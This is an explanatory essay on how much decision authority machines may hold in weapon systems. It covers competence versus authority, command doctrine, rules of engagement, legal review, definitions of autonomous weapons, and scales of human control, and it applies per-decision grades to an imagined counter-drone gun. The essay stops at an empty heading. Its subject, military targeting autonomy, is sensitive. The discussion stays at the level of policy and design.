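# Defining the technical competence and authority level of machine decisions in weapon systems

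## Authority, competence and command in weapon systems

A weapon system is a weapon together with the equipment that finds its targets, aims it and fires it. In many of these systems, a computer detects objects, classifies them as hostile or harmless, ranks them against one another and, in some systems, attacks them without waiting for a person. A force that buys such a machine has to settle in advance which of these decisions the machine may make, under what conditions, and what evidence would justify letting it. Engineers and lawyers both contribute to this work, but most of its vocabulary comes from military command, where people have long delegated decisions to subordinates they cannot watch.

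### Competence, authority and responsibility

A sergeant in an air-defence battery who has spent years learning to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones has the competence to identify a target, but she has no authority to fire without an order. If she fires anyway, she breaks discipline, even if the aircraft is hostile. Another sergeant might be ordered to fire on hostile aircraft without ever having been trained to identify them. If he shoots down an airliner, much of the blame falls on the officer who gave him the order.

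A sergeant can have technical competence or decision authority without having the other. Technical competence is a measured ability to make a stated decision correctly under stated conditions, and tests can establish it. Decision authority is permission to make a stated decision and act on it. A responsible person grants this permission to a human or a machine and can withdraw it, and no test score can substitute for that grant. Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happened. A machine can have competence and receive authority, but no court can try it and no superior can discipline it, so responsibility stays with the people who tested, approved and deployed it.

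A sensible arrangement keeps authority within competence and holds people responsible only for what they had the authority to decide. But competence alone does not confer authority. An airline captain may take the controls from a co-pilot who is the better flyer, and a force may refuse authority to a machine that has passed its tests. One such machine was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the weapon could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It tested successfully, but the Pentagon never put it into service because its leaders feared that the risk of hitting the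 wrong thing would grow with a wider search area or a longer flight. The same concern applies to every test result in this field, because a machine that is competent over one area for ten minutes may not be competent over a larger area for an hour.

### Command, control and delegation

The US military defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. SCSP (2024), a US policy institute, explains that a unit may take instructions on particular matters from several headquarters but has only one commander. The principle of unity of command exists so that everyone knows who that commander is. Commanders sit above other commanders in a chain, partly because one person can direct only so many people, according to a chapter for American officers (NDU Press, 2017).

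Command and control are hard to separate. In 2002, the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann complained in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* that the official definitions were circular, each using the other's terms, and wrote new ones. They defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and procedures that commanders devise to enable command and manage risk. In their example of firing a rifle, command is deciding when to pull the trigger, whether it is safe and whether to accept responsibility for the shot, while control is watching where the rounds land and correcting the aim. Under these definitions, a platoon commander who relays an order unchanged is only exercising control.

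On this account, a machine that fires within preset limits is exercising control, however difficult its calculations, and the person who set the limits exercised command. Pigeau and McCann explicitly assume that "only humans command". They argue partly that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, but this argument is weaker now that planning software can adapt a course of action to circumstances. They also argue that only humans accept responsibility for success or failure. This is the argument that matters for authority, and better software does not weaken it.

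Commanders delegate because they cannot be everywhere. In the nineteenth century the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wanted his officers to work from general directives instead of detailed orders. The practice grew into what armies now call mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and the subordinate chooses the means. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace how German doctrine then moved decisions down to junior leaders as battlefields became larger and faster. They also fear a reversal, in which a distant headquarters that can see every squad over a network may be tempted to direct them all. Delegation to machines could centralize command further, because whoever sets the engagement limits for a whole fleet of weapons makes, all at once, decisions that used to belong to many lieutenants.

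A commander who delegates a decision remains responsible for it. Before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower wrote a note accepting the blame if they failed, but he never had to issue it. Small Wars Journal uses the episode to show that the commander alone would have answered for the failure, even though thousands of people would have contributed to it.

In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, two American military lawyers, Cherry and Johnson, argue that delegation to a machine closely resembles delegation to soldiers. A Marine platoon receives a mission and its commander's intent, and may then act as it sees fit within the law, its orders and its standing procedures. A self-driving car can operate on its own within geographic limits and safety mechanisms that hand control back to a person. Cherry and Johnson argue that both are under command and control,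 and that an autonomous weapon is too.

The comparison holds for the limits themselves, but it is weaker for what happens when those limits turn out to be badly drawn. A Marine who meets a case that nobody foresaw can ask herself what the commander would want, and she can refuse an order to shoot civilians. Pigeau and McCann describe a strike tactic called work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing else. The business slows down because it depended on people solving small problems that no rule covered. A conventional target-matching weapon always works to rule, so anyone who delegates to it has to write down things that a commander could leave unsaid in an order to a sergeant.

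### Orders that open and close fire

Armed forces write many of those limits as rules of engagement, orders on when, where and against what their members may use force. The rules usually comply with the law and are often stricter than it, for political or practical reasons.

Air defence adds a shorter order, the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything that it has not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft has a broken transponder and nobody can identify it, the crew may not fire at it under "tight" but may shoot it down under "free". The radar and classifier have the same error in both cases, but a failure to identify an aircraft is far more dangerous to the people on board under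 "free". A competence figure therefore means little without knowing the order under which the machine will operate.

### The law of armed conflict and legal review

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to take the feasible steps that reduce civilian harm, such as checking what the target is, choosing a weapon and a time that endanger fewer people, and calling off the attack when the facts change.

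These duties make different demands on a machine. Distinction can involve telling a tank from a bus, which has a correct answer, so testers can count the machine's errors. It can also depend on facts that are harder to establish, such as whether a fighter is surrendering. Proportionality requires weighing the destruction of a bridge, for example, against civilian deaths, a judgement on which careful officers may disagree.

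Some of the duties also arise before the moment of firing. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) depicts the process as an iceberg, with the weapon's deployment as the visible tip. The levels below it are the strategic, which turns political aims into military objectives, the operational, which turns objectives into tasks, and the tactical, which directs particular units and weapons. A planner who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour has already done much of the work of distinguishing military targets from civilian ones. Planners have less room to do this in dynamic targeting, the compressed process for targets that appear too late for deliberate planning.

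Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires each state party to conduct a legal review of a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also calls for legal reviews. A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack.

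### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the same directive: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person, and selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which can attack without further input.

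The Department of Defense defines semi-autonomous weapon systems as those intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on a formation selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that patrols an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the two carry identical seekers.

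The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be counterintuitive. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a target group, and each of them finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. The Pentagon calls weapons of this kind semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. CNAS describes the difference as one of timing, in that a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a human activates it.

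Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. British doctrine in 2018 set a far more demanding test, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. In the same year, China told a United Nations expert group that the features of lethal autonomous weapons include an indiscriminate effect and no means of being stopped once started. Cherry and Johnson read this as an attempt to exclude only weapons that would be unlawful anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still finds no agreed definition in international forums. Within the American debate, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also describes a lack of agreement on what the term means.

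The US wording may change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No replacement text appears to have been published by early October. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. The definition would then include systems in which no single munition is autonomous but the targeting process behind it is.

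### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three phrases to describe a machine's authority. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without reporting back.

Phrases such as "in the loop" are useful as rough descriptions, but they do not settle who decides what, because an engagement contains many decisions and each phrase describes the human's place at only one of them. Imagine an air-defence computer that follows 200 objects, shows its operator the six it rates as threats, and fires only when she presses a button. She is in the loop for firing, but the computer alone decided that the other 194 objects did not merit her attention.

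People also use the phrases to mean different things. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised US targeting doctrine without publishing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When reporters asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report. Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions count as critical, and the phrase doesn't specify that.

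In February 2021, a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that US policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was mistaken. The policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but does not require a human to be in or on the loop.

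Having a human in the loop does not guarantee competence or a good decision either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They were dealing with gunboats at the time and believed the airliner was an attacking aircraft. CNAS blames cognitive overload and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown, though this is a guess that cannot be tested.

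### Delegation before artificial intelligence

Militaries have handed parts of an engagement to machines for at least eighty years. In May 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping the Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed "Fido", against German submarines. Hydrophones around its middle picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered towards it. The aircrew decided whether to attack and where to drop the torpedo, but nobody could correct it after that. The torpedo had little authority because its only task was to home in on the sound.

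In SAGE, the American continental air-defence network of the late 1950s, computers combined reports from many radars into tracks, each following one object over time, and showed operators which defences were in range to intercept. The operators gave the order to engage. Later the system could send updates to interceptors and missile units without a person relaying them. It is still common for machines to assemble the picture of the battle while people decide whether to attack, and the weakness of this arrangement is that those people rely on a picture they did not make.

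By the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system had automatic modes that could select and engage targets under supervision. Their designers were planning for raids with more incoming aircraft and missiles than a crew could handle one at a time. Crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. The authority given to the same machine therefore varies with the situation.

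CNAS concludes from this history that such weapons have proved effective, reliable and safe in attacks that humans initiated. Its history gives no error rates, so the claim rests largely on the absence of known disasters in the cases it chose. The evidence better supports its point that designers reduced the risk by restricting where the weapons operated. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, could release a torpedo at a submarine with no human involved, but it did not attack surface ships, and it lay in deep water where friendly submarines knew to stay away. Much of its safety came from where the Navy put it. A weapon used over a road or a town lacks that protection, so its safety depends more on the machine's own competence.

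### The order of the work

One machine can hold different authority over different decisions, so the first step is to divide an engagement into those decisions and grade how much authority the machine may have over each. Every component then needs a limit on what it may do, so that engineers know what to build and testers know what to test. Testers examine the machine alone and then together with its supervisor, because a supervisor who approves whatever appears on the screen catches no errors. Lawyers establish what law and policy allow the state to delegate. A responsible person uses these findings to decide how much authority the system receives, and a staff turns the decision into orders that a tired crew can follow. Somebody then has to keep the orders valid as software, weather and enemy tactics change, because test results provide little information about untested conditions.

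## Dividing an engagement into decisions and grading the machine's part

An imaginary air base defends itself against small drones with an automatic gun and a jammer, which can cut the radio link between some drones and their pilots. A computer turns signals from a radar and a camera into moving symbols on a screen, and one supervisor sits at the screen. The computer can also aim and fire the gun. In a quiet month the system tracks 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile drones and 990 are birds, light aircraft, hobbyists' drones and the base's own drones. On a raid night it tracks 100 objects, of which 50 are hostile drones.

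Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems had human-supervised autonomous modes. Those countries used them to protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

A commander who takes over such a gun will want to know how much the computer is allowed to do. This is hard to answer for the gun as a whole, because shooting down a single drone involves about ten decisions, and the computer may be good at some and poor at others.

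### Ten decisions in one engagement

Between the first radar echo and the end of the attack, the supervisor and the computer have to settle the following:

1. Detect: is something there, or is the signal only noise?
2. Track: does a new echo belong to an object already on the screen, and where is that object heading?
3. Classify: what kind of object is it, for example a bird, a quadcopter or a light aircraft?
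4. Identify: whose is it, and is it hostile?
5. Rank: which hostile objects are the most urgent?
6. Select: which of them will the base attack?
7. Assign a weapon: will the base use the gun or the jammer?
8. Fire: does the attack begin now?
9. Abort: should the attack stop, either before the first round or after it?
10. Assess: did the attack work, or does the base need to attack again?

Scharre and Horowitz give a similar list, which also includes aiming, homing and detonation. They add that some of these tasks matter more than others to human control.

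Classification and identification are easy to confuse. A good camera may be enough to classify a quadcopter by model, but not to identify whose it is, because the enemy, the base and local civilians can all buy the same model. A computer that classifies almost perfectly may therefore identify badly, and tests that measure only classification will not reveal the problem.

Ranking can also turn into selection without anyone intending it. If the computer puts one drone at the top of a list, a hurried supervisor will probably attack that one. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, considers ranked lists particularly risky for this reason, unless the operator has enough time and attention to think about the alternatives.

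Aborting needs its own entry because a force may sensibly give a machine more authority to stop an attack than to start one. For example, a computer that is not allowed to open fire could still be allowed to stop the gun when a friendly aircraft crosses its line of fire.

If the computer wrongly labels a drone as a bird and removes it from the supervisor's screen, she can't select it, however much authority she has over the gun. Software can also influence her choice without recommending anything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that merge many sensor feeds into one picture for commanders.

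### Why one grade for the whole weapon misleads

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms before it became controversial in weapons. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which system functions designers should automate, and how far, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each one anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

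The ten decisions fit roughly into these functions. Detecting and tracking acquire information, while classifying, identifying and ranking analyse it. Selecting a target, assigning a weapon and aborting are choices of action. Firing carries out the choice, and assessment starts the cycle again with new information.

For example, two guns might be graded on each function from 1, where a person does everything, to 5, where the machine acts alone. Gun A gets 5 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing it, 1 for choosing an action and 5 for carrying it out. Gun B gets 4 for all four, which means it acts unless somebody stops it. Both guns average 4, even though gun A fires only at what a person has chosen and gun B attacks whatever it picks unless a person intervenes. Taking the highest grade is no better, because it would make gun A look more autonomous. The average also has no real meaning,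 because the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

Published descriptions of real weapons disagree partly because of this. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends American ships against missiles, and a land version shoots at rockets and mortar rounds. *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* (Breeze, 2023) uses the spectrum in Britain's defence AI strategy, whose two lowest grades are "human operated" and "operator assisted", followed by "task autonomy" and "conditional autonomy". It places the Phalanx in the two lowest grades because a human operator decides or authorises. *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016), a study from a NATO-affiliated air power centre in Germany, says the gun can fire automatically within seconds of detecting a target, once someone has switched on that mode. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*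 (Amoroso and Tamburrini) treats it as a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself while a human keeps the power to override it. Each description may be right about some mode or decision, but a buyer who read only one would be badly informed.

The same difficulty arises within a single flight. Jeffrey Caton, writing for the U.S. Army War College in 2015, quotes a Pentagon rule that an aircraft under remote control is not autonomous. He then describes an aircraft that flies on autopilot while an operator steers a camera remotely. The rule does not sensibly classify this combination. Caton lets his categories of autonomy overlap because the parts of one weapon may run in different modes at different stages of a mission.

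Scharre and Horowitz trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which people use for three independent things. The first is the relationship between the human and the machine, which phrases such as "human in the loop" describe. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a tripwire to a robot that teaches itself to walk. The third is the kind of decision it makes. A toaster and a landmine are both simple switches that work without a human once set, and they differ only in that the toaster decides when to stop heating bread and the landmine decides when to kill somebody.

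Haider and Catarrasi take a different view of complexity, writing that more automation typically means less human interaction is required. The landmine is a strong counterexample, because it is about as simple as a weapon can be and no human takes part when it goes off. Complexity does matter for testing, since a learning system is harder to examine than a tripwire. But replacing the base's classifier with a more sophisticated one changes what the computer can do without changing its permission to fire, which the commander sets.

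### The scales

Most grading of machines descends from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how human operators and computers could share the control of such vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Their ten levels are still the usual starting point, generally in a wording that dates from 2000:

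- At level 1 the computer offers no help.
- At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
- At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to.
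- At level 10 it decides and acts, ignoring the person.

The ten levels measure several things on one scale. Levels 2 to 4 concern the quality of the machine's advice, levels 5 and 6 concern whose decision starts the action, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the machine tells the person afterwards. A weapon could give excellent advice and poor reports, or the reverse, and no single level would describe it.

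British defence researchers devised a shorter scale around 2000 for fast-jet pilots. The scale, called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), grades what the computer is permitted to do. At level 0 the pilot does everything. The computer advises only on request at level 1 and volunteers advice at level 2. At level 3 it advises and then acts if the pilot authorises it, at level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes the action, and at level 5 it runs the task by itself, though the pilot can still interrupt. The pilot sets a level for each task, before or during the flight, and so could let the computer manage the fuel while keeping every decision about weapons.

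The US National Institute of Standards and Technology led the development of Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). ALFUS users score an unmanned system on mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone scores lower than one that crosses a ruined city alone. This helps buyers compare robots, but two of the three scores measure how difficult a job the machine can do, which is closer to competence than to authority. A buyer can't tell from a high score whether the machine needs human approval before it fires.

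Haider and Catarrasi proposed a common baseline for NATO with four levels of human interaction. Under manual control, the machine only carries out commands. Under authorisation, it recommends an action and waits for approval. Under override, it announces its chosen action and proceeds unless the operator aborts it. Under supervision, it acts without human interaction, and the operator may learn of the action during or after the event. The term "supervision" may confuse readers of American policy, in which a supervised weapon is one that a person can stop.

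Haider and Catarrasi pair these levels with three kinds of machine. An automated machine follows a fixed sequence. An autonomic machine, a term they borrow from IBM's work on self-managing computers, chooses from a fixed set of actions to reach a goal set by humans. An autonomous machine would decide its own courses of action without such bounds, and they do not expect one soon. By these definitions the base's gun is at most autonomic, although it can be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. Haider and Catarrasi also argue that automated and autonomic machines always respond the same way to the same inputs, and only look unpredictable because the world keeps changing. This argument fits fixed software, but it is harder to reconcile with their remark that an autonomic machine might learn from earlier outcomes, because a machine that keeps learning can respond differently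 to the same drone a week later.

Sharkey wrote a scale specifically for attacks, in guidelines for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons. His five levels are these:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve.
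4. A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who belong to the same committee, changed the last two of Sharkey's levels. In their fourth level, the program selects and engages targets while a supervising human can still override its choices and abort the attack. Sharkey's veto comes before the attack begins, so the new wording is a better fit for a gun that is already firing. It also omits the time limit, which was the most worrying feature of Sharkey's fourth level. In their fifth level, the program works from goals that people defined when they planned the mission or activated the weapon.

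| Scale | What its users grade | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, ten levels | How a person and a computer share a choice and its execution | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| PACT, levels 0 to 5 | The computer's permission for one cockpit task | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| ALFUS | Difficulty of mission, difficulty of environment, independence from humans | No fixed place | No fixed place |
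| Haider and Catarrasi, four levels | The human's part in a machine's action | Authorisation | Override |
| Sharkey, five levels | The human's part in selecting and attacking a target | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, five levels | The same, including the power to stop an attack under way | Level 3 | Level 4 |

An order should state in words what the computer may do, because a level number is dangerous without the name of its scale. Suppose an order gives the base's computer "level 4" for firing. A crew that has learned Sheridan and Verplank's levels will think the computer may only suggest a shot, while a crew that has learned Sharkey's will think it may shoot unless somebody vetoes in time. The word "higher" is also ambiguous, because Amoroso and Tamburrini call levels 1 and 2 the higher levels of human control, while an engineer would probably call them the lower levels of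 autonomy.

### Approval, veto and silence

Replacing approval with veto moves the supervisor from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and changes what happens when she does nothing. If she faints, loses her screen or is busy with another drone, a gun subject only to her veto still fires, whereas one that needs her approval does not.

At the base, the difference between approval and veto becomes severe during a raid. Suppose the radar detects drones 3 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, so they arrive in one minute. The supervisor needs ten seconds to look at each object and decide, so if ten arrive together, she can deal with six at most. If the gun needs her approval, the other four reach the base without being fired on. If she has only a veto, the gun can fire at any of those four that the computer has labelled hostile, even if one is a friendly drone returning to base. The choice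 between approval and veto therefore determines whether her limited time endangers the people she is defending or whoever is flying nearby.

Sharkey rejects the veto level outright. He argues that letting an attack go ahead unless a human intervenes undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians, and that time pressure leads people to suppress doubt and accept the computer's suggestion. This argument is strong for a weapon over a town, where hesitating usually saves lives. It is weaker for a gun shooting at incoming mortar rounds, because hesitating can kill the people the gun protects and few harmless objects fly like a mortar round. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that difference and think the veto level may be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Small drones are a harder case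 than mortar rounds because hobbyists and friendly forces also fly small drones.

Sharkey also rejects level 3, in which a human approves a target that the program has picked, because he expects people to trust the program too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it in some settings as an exception to a general rule of human choice. The two sets of guidelines came from one committee and use nearly the same five levels, but they differ on which levels are tolerable. A scale makes the disagreement precise, but it doesn't determine which level a commander should grant.

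The boundary between approval and veto is also less sharp than it appears on the scales. A supervisor who has two seconds to approve a shot, and sees only a red symbol on her screen, has little control over it. She would have much more with five minutes to veto the same shot, a clear camera picture and a working telephone, yet the scales rank approval as the greater degree of human control. A weapon's grade should therefore include the time available for the decision and the minimum information the supervisor must have. Otherwise, designers can meet the grade by providing an approval button without giving the supervisor time to think.

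### The case against levels

Some experienced critics would abandon the scales. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop arguing about levels of autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz connect that advice to the many published sets of levels that rarely match one another. The Board also thought that the scales directed designers' attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operators work together. It thought they encouraged people to imagine a vehicle running at one level for a whole mission, too. It wanted designers to state which functions they assigned to people and which to computers, and how that division would change between phases of the mission.

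Another objection comes from civilian law. Car makers use a scale of six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. Tony Gillespie, a British engineer who writes about the specification of autonomous weapons, reports that the Law Commissions of the United Kingdom found in 2022 that such levels are legally meaningless for vehicles. After a crash, a court has to establish who was answerable for the driving at that moment, but a label such as "level 3" describes the car's design. The Commissions proposed that a regulator should authorise particular self-driving features, and that the person in the driving seat should not be answerable for how the car drives while such a feature is engaged.

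Both objections are strong against a single level for a whole machine but much weaker against a level for one decision under one set of conditions. The Board's remedy, an explicit division of functions that changes with the mission, is close to a table of such levels. The Commissions' remedy also attaches permission to a particular feature. A cockpit scale like PACT already works task by task, so designers do not have to choose between a crude ladder and no grades at all. Caton's paper urges policymakers to treat autonomy as varying with context and mission, which supports finer grades. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has moved in the same direction, from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

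Part of the legal objection still applies, because a level for one decision, like a level for a car, is not a rule of law. It gains force only when a person with the power to grant it puts it in an order. A prosecutor would then ask who signed the order and what that person knew. The Board's complaint about teamwork also still applies, because a grade describes how work is divided between human and machine and cannot show that they perform well together.

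Finer grades have drawbacks. Ten decisions under two conditions make 20 entries. Distinguishing day from night, and then whether friendly aircraft are flying, raises that to 80, far more than a tired supervisor can remember. A lawyer drafting a treaty might reasonably want something simpler too. Some steps may also be impossible to grade. A neural network that takes in camera images and outputs "engage" or "ignore" may have no separate step for identifying the object, so nobody can grade that step or withhold permission for it. The gun's buyer has to require separate outputs in the contract, because they may be very hard to add later.

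A machine with a higher grade on a scale is not always better. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, published by a NATO strategic headquarters, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue that high levels of autonomy are not necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that the best arrangements combine human and machine control. At the base, a computer that tracks 100 objects smoothly may leave the supervisor more time to decide about the three that matter. Automating the tracking would then increase her control over the firing.

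### Grades for the base's gun

The base's staff can adapt Sharkey's five levels to any of the ten decisions. At level 1 a person makes the decision. At level 2 the computer offers options and a person chooses. At level 3 the computer proposes one answer and waits for approval. At level 4 its answer stands unless the supervisor vetoes it within a stated time, and at level 5 it acts alone. For detection or classification, "acting" means putting a result on the screen and passing it to the next step.

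The staff then draft a grade for each decision in each of the two conditions. These grades are proposals, and testers may find that the computer's performance doesn't justify them.

| Decision | Quiet month | Raid night | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 | 5 | No person can read raw radar echoes fast enough |
| Track | 5 | 5 | The same |
| Classify | 4 | 5 | The supervisor has time to correct labels only in the quiet month |
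| Identify | 3 | 4 | Ownership is hard to judge from a camera picture |
| Rank | 4 | 5 | Arrival times change every second in a raid |
| Select | 2 | 4 | In the quiet month a person can choose, or choose nothing |
| Assign a weapon | 3 | 5 | Both the gun and the jammer can harm bystanders, but a raid leaves no time to compare them |
| Fire | 3 | 4 | The attack waits for a person unless a raid makes waiting too costly |
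| Abort | 5 | 5 | The computer may stop without asking, and so may the supervisor |
| Assess | 3 | 4 | A wrong "destroyed" lets a drone through, and a wrong "missed" prolongs the shooting |

The quiet month has ten times as many objects as the raid night, but it is far less demanding for the supervisor. A thousand objects in 30 days is about 33 a day, which would take her and her colleagues on other shifts roughly half an hour a day at a minute each. People can look at everything, as long as the computer leaves the supposed birds on the screen. There is little reason to give the computer more than level 3 for firing, since a hostile drone appears only about once every three days and 99 of every 100 objects are harmless.

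On the raid night the staff ask for level 4 for identifying, selecting and firing. This formally gives the supervisor three vetoes, but all three fall within the same ten seconds, and she will use them as one. The staff worry most about the grade for identification, because 50 of the 100 objects are not hostile and a wrong label at that step carries through to firing unless she catches it. They can reduce the danger without changing the software by keeping the base's own drones on the ground until the raid is over, though birds and hobbyists' aircraft will still be in the air.

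Abort differs from the other decisions because the supervisor keeps her own full power to stop the gun, whereas Level 5 usually means that a person has a reduced role. If either she or the computer stops the gun, resuming fire counts as a new decision to fire. This arrangement protects anything in the air more than it protects the base, because a computer that aborts too readily will let hostile drones through.

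Even a complete table does not specify what the computer may physically do at each level, such as how many rounds it may fire and in which directions. Gillespie uses the term "authorised power" for the actions that a component may take without referring to its superior.

Somebody must also decide which column of the table applies, and the staff give that decision to the base commander, at level 1. If the computer could change columns by itself when it counted, say, 20 hostile objects in an hour, a large flock of birds that it mistook for drones would raise its authority over the gun when its labels were least reliable.

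## Setting a limit of action for each component

An engineer could not build the base's gun from the draft grades alone, because they set no physical limits on its fire and leave open what should happen if no permitted shot would work. Tony Gillespie, the British engineer who reported the Law Commissions' objection to levels, describes a method for writing these limits in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022). Each component has its own set of permitted actions and checks that set before it acts.

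### Authorised power

Gillespie calls this set the component's authorised power. He defines it as "the range of actions that a node is allowed to implement" without consulting the node above it, and he bars all other actions. A node is a decision-making unit in a hierarchy and can be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two.

The bar on all other actions determines what happens in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the base's staff forbid the gun to fire towards the barracks or the road. If a visiting unit later pitches tents to the east, the gun may fire over them until somebody updates the list. If the staff instead permit fire only over an empty heath to the north, the tents are safe from the start. But this limit also rules out some shots that a sensible gunner would take.

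The idea grew out of work on unmanned aircraft at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm. In 2010 Gillespie and his colleague Robin West set out four principles of the law of armed conflict: necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. *Drone Laws* (2011), a critical summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes their central problem as identifying which "authorized entities" in the aircraft's command and control chain could become non-human and still meet the legal requirements. They thought that people were better at qualitative decisions and machines at quantitative ones, so the next step was turning qualitative criteria into quantitative ones. They also wrote that a fully autonomous armed system might never be acceptable.

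They start from a chain of human posts, each with some authority, and then ask which posts a machine could fill. Engineers who start from the machine's abilities may never write down what authority the post carried. Gillespie's *Systems Engineering for Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2019), which he cites as the source of the definition of authorised power, includes a worked example of the limits that international law places on autonomous weapons. The 2022 article extends the method to civilian teams of people and machines.

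### Tracing a decision to a person

Gillespie condenses the legal position into one requirement, that an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for any decision or action by the system to an identifiable person or role-holder in either the organisation that uses the system or the one that supplies it. Including role-holders is useful because officers change posts every few years, and an enquiry may begin long after the person who set a limit has left.

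An enquiry into an attack may need to look beyond the person who released the weapon. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, retells Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot never sees the target. Other people chose it, checked that the attack would be lawful, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the weapons. The aircraft's computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot authorises it, and the bombs guide themselves by satellite navigation. If the compound turns out to be a school, the pilot can explain very little about why it was bombed.

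Gillespie's method makes such a chain easier to follow, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever specifies which problems a node must refer upward. He acknowledges that this person is responsible for safety. At the base, this would be the staff officer who sets the confidence level the computer must reach before it classifies a drone as hostile. The officer may set that level a year before the raid, so the system's records should include who set each limit and when, along with what the gun did.

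### A hierarchy of nodes

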